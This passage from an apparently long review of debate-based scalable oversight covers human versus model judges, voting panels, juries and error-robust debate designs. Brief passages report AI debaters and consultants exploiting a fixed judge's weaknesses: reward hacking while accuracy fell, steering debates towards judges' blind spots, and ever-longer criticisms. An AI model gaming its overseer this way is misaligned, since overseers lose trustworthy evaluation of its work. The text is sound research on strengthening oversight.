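Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. People could get the same result by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest, so it may not show successful oversight, even though the participants apparently knew when not to believe the model.

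Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55% overall. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model only when they don't know, they will be right 82% of the time (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%). They outperform the model without catching any of its mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered alone. This advantage would disappear if the model knew everything the person knows.

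In the 2022 data on general-knowledge questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best on the questions where they sent no messages. This would be expected if most of the benefit came from people using their own knowledge and quickly deferring to the model. But people may also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. The researchers found no such pattern for QuALITY questions, where participants hadn't read the story and couldn't know the answer beforehand. They conclude only that the simple strategy probably contributed to the earlier result.

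Because judges can do so well by simply deferring to the model, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it selects as correct. They knew of no published test in which any method had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Carro's debates probably wouldn't outperform it, since several commercial language models answered 85% to 93% of the same questions correctly when asked directly. However, deferring to the model works only as long as the model is honest, and debate is meant to avoid relying on that assumption.

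### When a majority vote helps

Asking several judges and taking a majority vote is an obvious way to reduce the effect of one person's false beliefs. If three judges are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A panel of three judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the panel's accuracy is 42.5%. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction the judges already lean.

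Shared mistakes can remove the benefit even if the average judge is better than chance. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other half, where most people have the same misconception. Their average accuracy is 60%, but larger panels do worse:

| Judges on the panel | 60% on every question | 45% on every question | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest |
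|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 42.5% | 59.4% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 39.2% | 56.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 36.7% | 53.9% |

On the misleading questions, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. An experimenter who knows only that the average judge is right 60% of the time can't tell whether a panel would help.

### Panels of three

For their voting analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already given verdicts into 72 groups of three. Each group's members had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it (p = .028). When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

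These gains of 19.4 points are the largest in the human experiments. Most of the gain seems to come from the debate, although the researchers present voting as the best way to use several judges. The same 216 people improved by 13 points individually. By the formula for three judges, each point of individual improvement adds about 1.5 points to the panel's accuracy when accuracy is close to 50%, so we would expect a gain of about 19.5 points. Voting also lowers the starting figure, because individuals who are slightly below 50% form panels that are further below it.

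After the same debate, a panel was probably only a few percentage points more accurate than one of its members, and 72 panels are too few to measure a difference that small. Weighting votes by confidence made two more of the 72 panels correct, so its advantage is just as uncertain.

The panels' accuracy depended heavily on who was on them:

| Background belief of most panel members | Majority right before debate | Majority right after debate |
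|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| False | 19.4% | 41.7% |

Panels on which most judges started out wrong improved by 22 points but were still wrong more often than not. Carro and colleagues knew the answers, so they could make sure that half the judges started out right, but a developer who doesn't know the answers can't do this and may end up with mistaken majorities on whole subjects.

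### Does it help if judges talk to each other?

Discussion might correct misunderstandings that a vote would leave uncorrected. To test this, Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four judges read a debate and then discuss it in a chat room. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator, encouraged everyone to take part, and ended the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

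In another version, each person discussed the debate with two language models that defended opposite answers, without being told they were language models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose by 5 points. The judges had all read the same transcript, so they may have had little new information to offer each other. Discussion also makes verdicts less independent, which reduces the benefit of a later vote.

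### Juries and shared blind spots

The debaters in these experiments defended the statements they were given, but an AI system trained to win debates could look for subjects on which judges tend to be wrong and steer the argument there. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at UK AISI, argues that this makes debate vulnerable even if judges are right most of the time. He proposes replacing individual judges with juries of people.

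For example, suppose a judge can be fooled on 10% of subjects. A debater who finds those subjects could win almost every debate by steering towards them, even though the judge would be right on around 90% of ordinary test questions. If three jurors can each be fooled on their own random 10% of subjects, at least two of them can be fooled on only 2.8% of subjects. The debater then has far fewer subjects to exploit and may not be able to connect the question to any of them.

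Voudouris adds that juries work only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that they can make errors worse when jurors share biases. In the example, if all three jurors can be fooled on the same 10% of subjects, the debater has as many opportunities to mislead the jury as before. Recruiting jurors from one online platform, in one language and one country, makes such shared weaknesses more likely. Even a varied jury may share biases that most people have, such as a preference for longer or more confident arguments.

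The voting results above don't test this proposal, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, because their debaters couldn't choose what to argue about. A proper test would reward debaters for finding a jury's weak points and measure how much harder this is than finding an individual's.

### Designing debates for judges who make mistakes

Another approach is to accept that judges will sometimes be wrong and require arguments that hold even when they are. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) describes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions, ε (epsilon), incorrectly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that share. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds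 whichever answers Bob replaces.

If Alice's claim depends on a single human judgment, Bob can reverse that judgment and win. If many separate judgments support her claim, he may run out of replacements before he can defeat it. The rule protects the judge from arguments that work only because of a few mistakes, but it also rejects some honest arguments that lack this extra support.

Whether this works depends on which questions count towards the share. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters might steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Irving points out that a developer could instead count the questions that debates end on, which are easy to observe once the debaters are trained. But these questions may be very strange, and a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of a low error rate on strange ones.

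Bob also needs to say in advance which answers he would replace, or he could change his mind to suit each debate. No one could list every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human answer, similar to cross-examination. The developer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many human answers. However, the copy may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

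In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. He also worried that Bob could use all his replacements on the few questions that matter to one debate, so Alice would lose even when she was right. Irving replied that developers can sometimes estimate the error rate by giving the same questions to teams with more time and expertise. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the margin for human error by how much the system can tolerate and still be useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

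## Can language models replace human judges in these experiments?

Many debate experiments now use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. This lets researchers compare far more formats than they could with human judges. But model judges don't reliably predict how people respond to a debate. When researchers gave people and models debates from the same set, people became more accurate and most of the models did not.

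### Why researchers use model judges

Researchers use language models as judges mainly because they are cheaper and faster than people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. At $1.30 per judgment, a realistic price for a crowd worker, 75,000 human verdicts would cost almost $100,000.

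Training needs even more verdicts. If a developer has a model make 100,000 attempts at problems and wants eight verdicts on each, that comes to 800,000 verdicts. They would cost just over $1 million at the same price, and training has to wait for them.

Model judges also allow cleaner comparisons. A model has no memory of the debates it has already judged, so researchers can change one detail of a transcript, such as the order of the speeches, and keep everything else the same, including the judge. A person would remember the first version, which could influence their second verdict.

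A thousand verdicts from one model measure precisely how that model responds, but unlike verdicts from a thousand people, they all share the same model's blind spots. When Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels of model judges from three to seven, accuracy did not change significantly.

### What the substitution assumes

Using a model in place of a person assumes that the model misjudges the same debates as people, not just the same number of them. Suppose a model and a typical crowd worker judge the same 100 debates, and each gets 80 right. If they get the same 20 wrong, a format that fixes the model's mistakes will probably help people too. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share only about four, and the format may not help with the other 16 debates that the person gets wrong.

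Researchers can compare formats without fully meeting this assumption. If they only want to know whether format A is better than format B, the model can be more accurate than people overall, as long as both judge better with the same format. But it is hard to know whether they do without testing people as well.

### Early experiments with model judges

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes training a judge and debaters together on QuALITY questions, with the judge learning from the correct answers. On 500 questions outside the training set, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A model's accuracy as a judge therefore depends partly on how much training it has had. The update lists experiments with human judges as a next step.

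In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explicitly used models as stand-ins for human judges. They tested four judge models on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine sets.

Debate did less well when compared with judges answering alone. Most judges did better with debate when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Without a hidden text, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

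The researchers suspect that models are trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates. If so, experiments with model judges may underestimate how well debate works, for a reason that doesn't apply to human judges.

They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In the QuALITY experiments, human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater chose evidence badly. The tasks were very different, so this is only weak evidence that models and people fail for different reasons.

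For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts of human judges from the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues. Before training, the model was overconfident and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. Afterwards it was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

The trained judge was right 77% of the time after debate, 75% after double consultancy and 68% after ordinary consultancy. These comparisons do not include a judge answering alone. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, but training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve its accuracy.

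Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the same debaters would win with another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Win rates for different versions of the debater correlated at 0.98 between the two judges. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to appeal to the peculiarities of one judge. Adding a second judge is a useful check on any result from a single model judge, though two related models may share weaknesses that people don't have.

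Training a judge model on human verdicts is a sensible way to make it resemble people, but which people it resembles depends on who gave the verdicts. These came from practised judges, so the model probably resembles them more than it resembles crowd workers. Crowd workers may even be closer to the untrained model in how often they side with a lone consultant. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people did so in nearly three quarters of sessions, about as often as GPT-4-Turbo did before training.

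### When does a critic help a weak judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a format that needs no hidden text. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic then agrees or disagrees with the solution, both give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Unlike in most debates in this field, the critic is not assigned a side, so it never has to defend a claim it has assessed as false.

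In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For solutions that the judge calls correct, precision (P) is the share that really are correct. Recall (R) is the share of all correct solutions that the judge recognises. These combine into

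F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers calculated F1 in the same way for wrong solutions and averaged the two figures. The results for the five pairs of models were:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
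| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

Debate could raise a judge's macro-F1 without raising its accuracy, just by making it less likely to call solutions correct. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A judge that calls 90% of solutions correct at random has an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of about 40%. If it calls only half of them correct at random, its accuracy is still 50%, but its macro-F1 rises to 50%. This effect can't fully explain the gains here, because in the three pairs that benefited, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate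 of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same.

The judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited. According to the researchers, for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

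To study the second condition, the researchers looked at how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the pairs that benefited, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate. The critic's presence seems to have made this judge check less.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, as the researchers say, because there are only five pairs. In a later summary that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues report that the same three pairs improved.

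The result also provides little evidence about dishonest critics. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own score. The judges could have reached this level largely by trusting a critic that was usually right. A critic that had to attack correct solutions half the time would be a harder test.

It is unclear which of these judges a crowd worker would resemble. A crowd worker who can't program can't easily check a critic's claim about code, and might summarise the dispute and guess, as gpt-oss-20B apparently did. But the same worker could check many claims about a visual puzzle by looking at the puzzle.

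### People and models judging the same debates

The best comparison of human and model judges comes from Carro and colleagues, because both judged debates from one set. The set had 100 questions, with a debate on each question in two versions that differed in the order of the arguments. Each judge answered the question before and after reading the debate:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
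|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

People in the main debate group gained 16 points. GPT-5.2 was the only model that improved significantly, and its improvement was barely significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant. Consultancy also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate did not do clearly better than consultancy.

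A researcher who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that these debates mislead judges, while one who tested only GPT-5.2 would have concluded the opposite. Neither model's results would have predicted how much people gained.

Part of the difference comes from how many questions the judges could already answer correctly. Most of the answers were probably in the models' training data. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points but can lose far more.

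A judge's starting accuracy can determine whether debate helps or hurts. In the human debate group, about 35% of the judges who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If a judge that started at 85% accuracy changed its mind at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to about 81%. At these rates, debate helps only judges who start below roughly 77%. This calculation is only an illustration, because a model that knows an answer should be harder to mislead than a person who guessed it. But it shows that a model could react to debate exactly as people do and still lose accuracy where they gained it.

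Choosing a model that knows less does not solve the problem. Gemma-3-4b knew less than the larger models, but it did no better than chance after reading the debates. A layperson who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft may still be able to follow an argument about them, while a small model may lack that ability as well as the knowledge. Hiding a text from the judge works better because even a capable model can then start without knowing the answer, provided the text was not in its training data.

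Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models false beliefs. For example, they told a judge to answer as someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed, but to change its mind if the debate contained good enough reasons. People who really held such beliefs improved from 20% to 44% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

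These instructions may conflict, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that refuses to change its mind may be playing its assigned role well. The results differ so much between models that no model is a safe substitute for a person with a false belief.

### Training debaters with a model judge

Developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. For that purpose, a model has to work as a judge but doesn't have to stand in for a person. Google DeepMind tested this use in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the scores that people supply in RLHF.

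Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play two roles: Alice, who solved difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised Alice's solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that it was correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge did not change during training.

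Debaters trained against a fixed model judge can learn to exploit its weaknesses. To test whether a critic, Bob, reduced this problem, the researchers compared debate with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the training without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

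Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's lasting accuracy may matter more than the 2-point gain, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

The benefit depended on limiting the length of the criticism. In early runs without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but that may be too little space to explain a subtle mistake.

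A further test suggests that the judge was hard to persuade of the truth. The researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob learned to do this only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself.

Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, so a person supervising a far more capable AI may fail in different ways. The experiment is good evidence that debate can make training with a model judge more stable on mathematics problems, but it did not test human judges.

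### What a model judge can test

Model judges are most useful for studying the debate format. Some of their results match those from human judges. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from letting the judge ask questions, with either human or model judges, and preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* showed none either.

The number of rounds also made little difference in most experiments. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges that benefited from debate gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. Counter-arguments likewise had almost no effect in the two-turn experiment with human judges.

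But Kenton and colleagues found an exception in their 2026 training experiment. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from Alice made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. The rebuttal didn't help with the stronger judge. The value of another round depends on the judge, so testing with a strong model may not reveal whether a crowd worker would need one.

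Researchers can also use model judges to study how the order of the answers affects judgements. In the 2024 study, model judges often favoured the answer in a particular position, more so in debates than in the other formats. Showing every debate in both orders did not change average accuracy, so Kenton and colleagues recommend randomising the order, which takes half as much computation. Randomising is a good precaution with human judges too, but researchers can't use a model's preference to estimate how strong people's is.

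Crowd workers in the single-turn experiment slightly favoured longer arguments, and so did the judge in the mathematics experiment. Researchers can use a model judge to detect that a format rewards long speeches, but not to find the best word limit for people, who get tired and may stop reading.

Other questions require human judges. A model doesn't share crowd workers' incentive to hurry through a transcript and start the next paid task, so it can't show how many workers will skip the arguments. It may also misread different parts of a debate than people do. Researchers therefore need human judges to find out how often people misread debates, as the judge in the Russian spy debate did, and whether a clearer format prevents this.

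Prior beliefs are the strongest reason to test people, because instructions to hold a belief had such different effects on different models. Panels are another reason, because discussion made almost no difference among people but did affect some panels of models. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the majority after the debate changed its answer during discussion in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they contained different models with different assigned backgrounds, but it didn't improve accuracy when they contained copies of one model.

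Researchers could test whether a model can replace human judges by giving both the same transcripts and comparing which debates each gets wrong. Comparing average accuracy isn't enough, because two judges with the same score may share no more mistakes than chance would produce. Several people would also need to judge each transcript, so that researchers could distinguish debates that mislead most people from debates that one person happened to misread.
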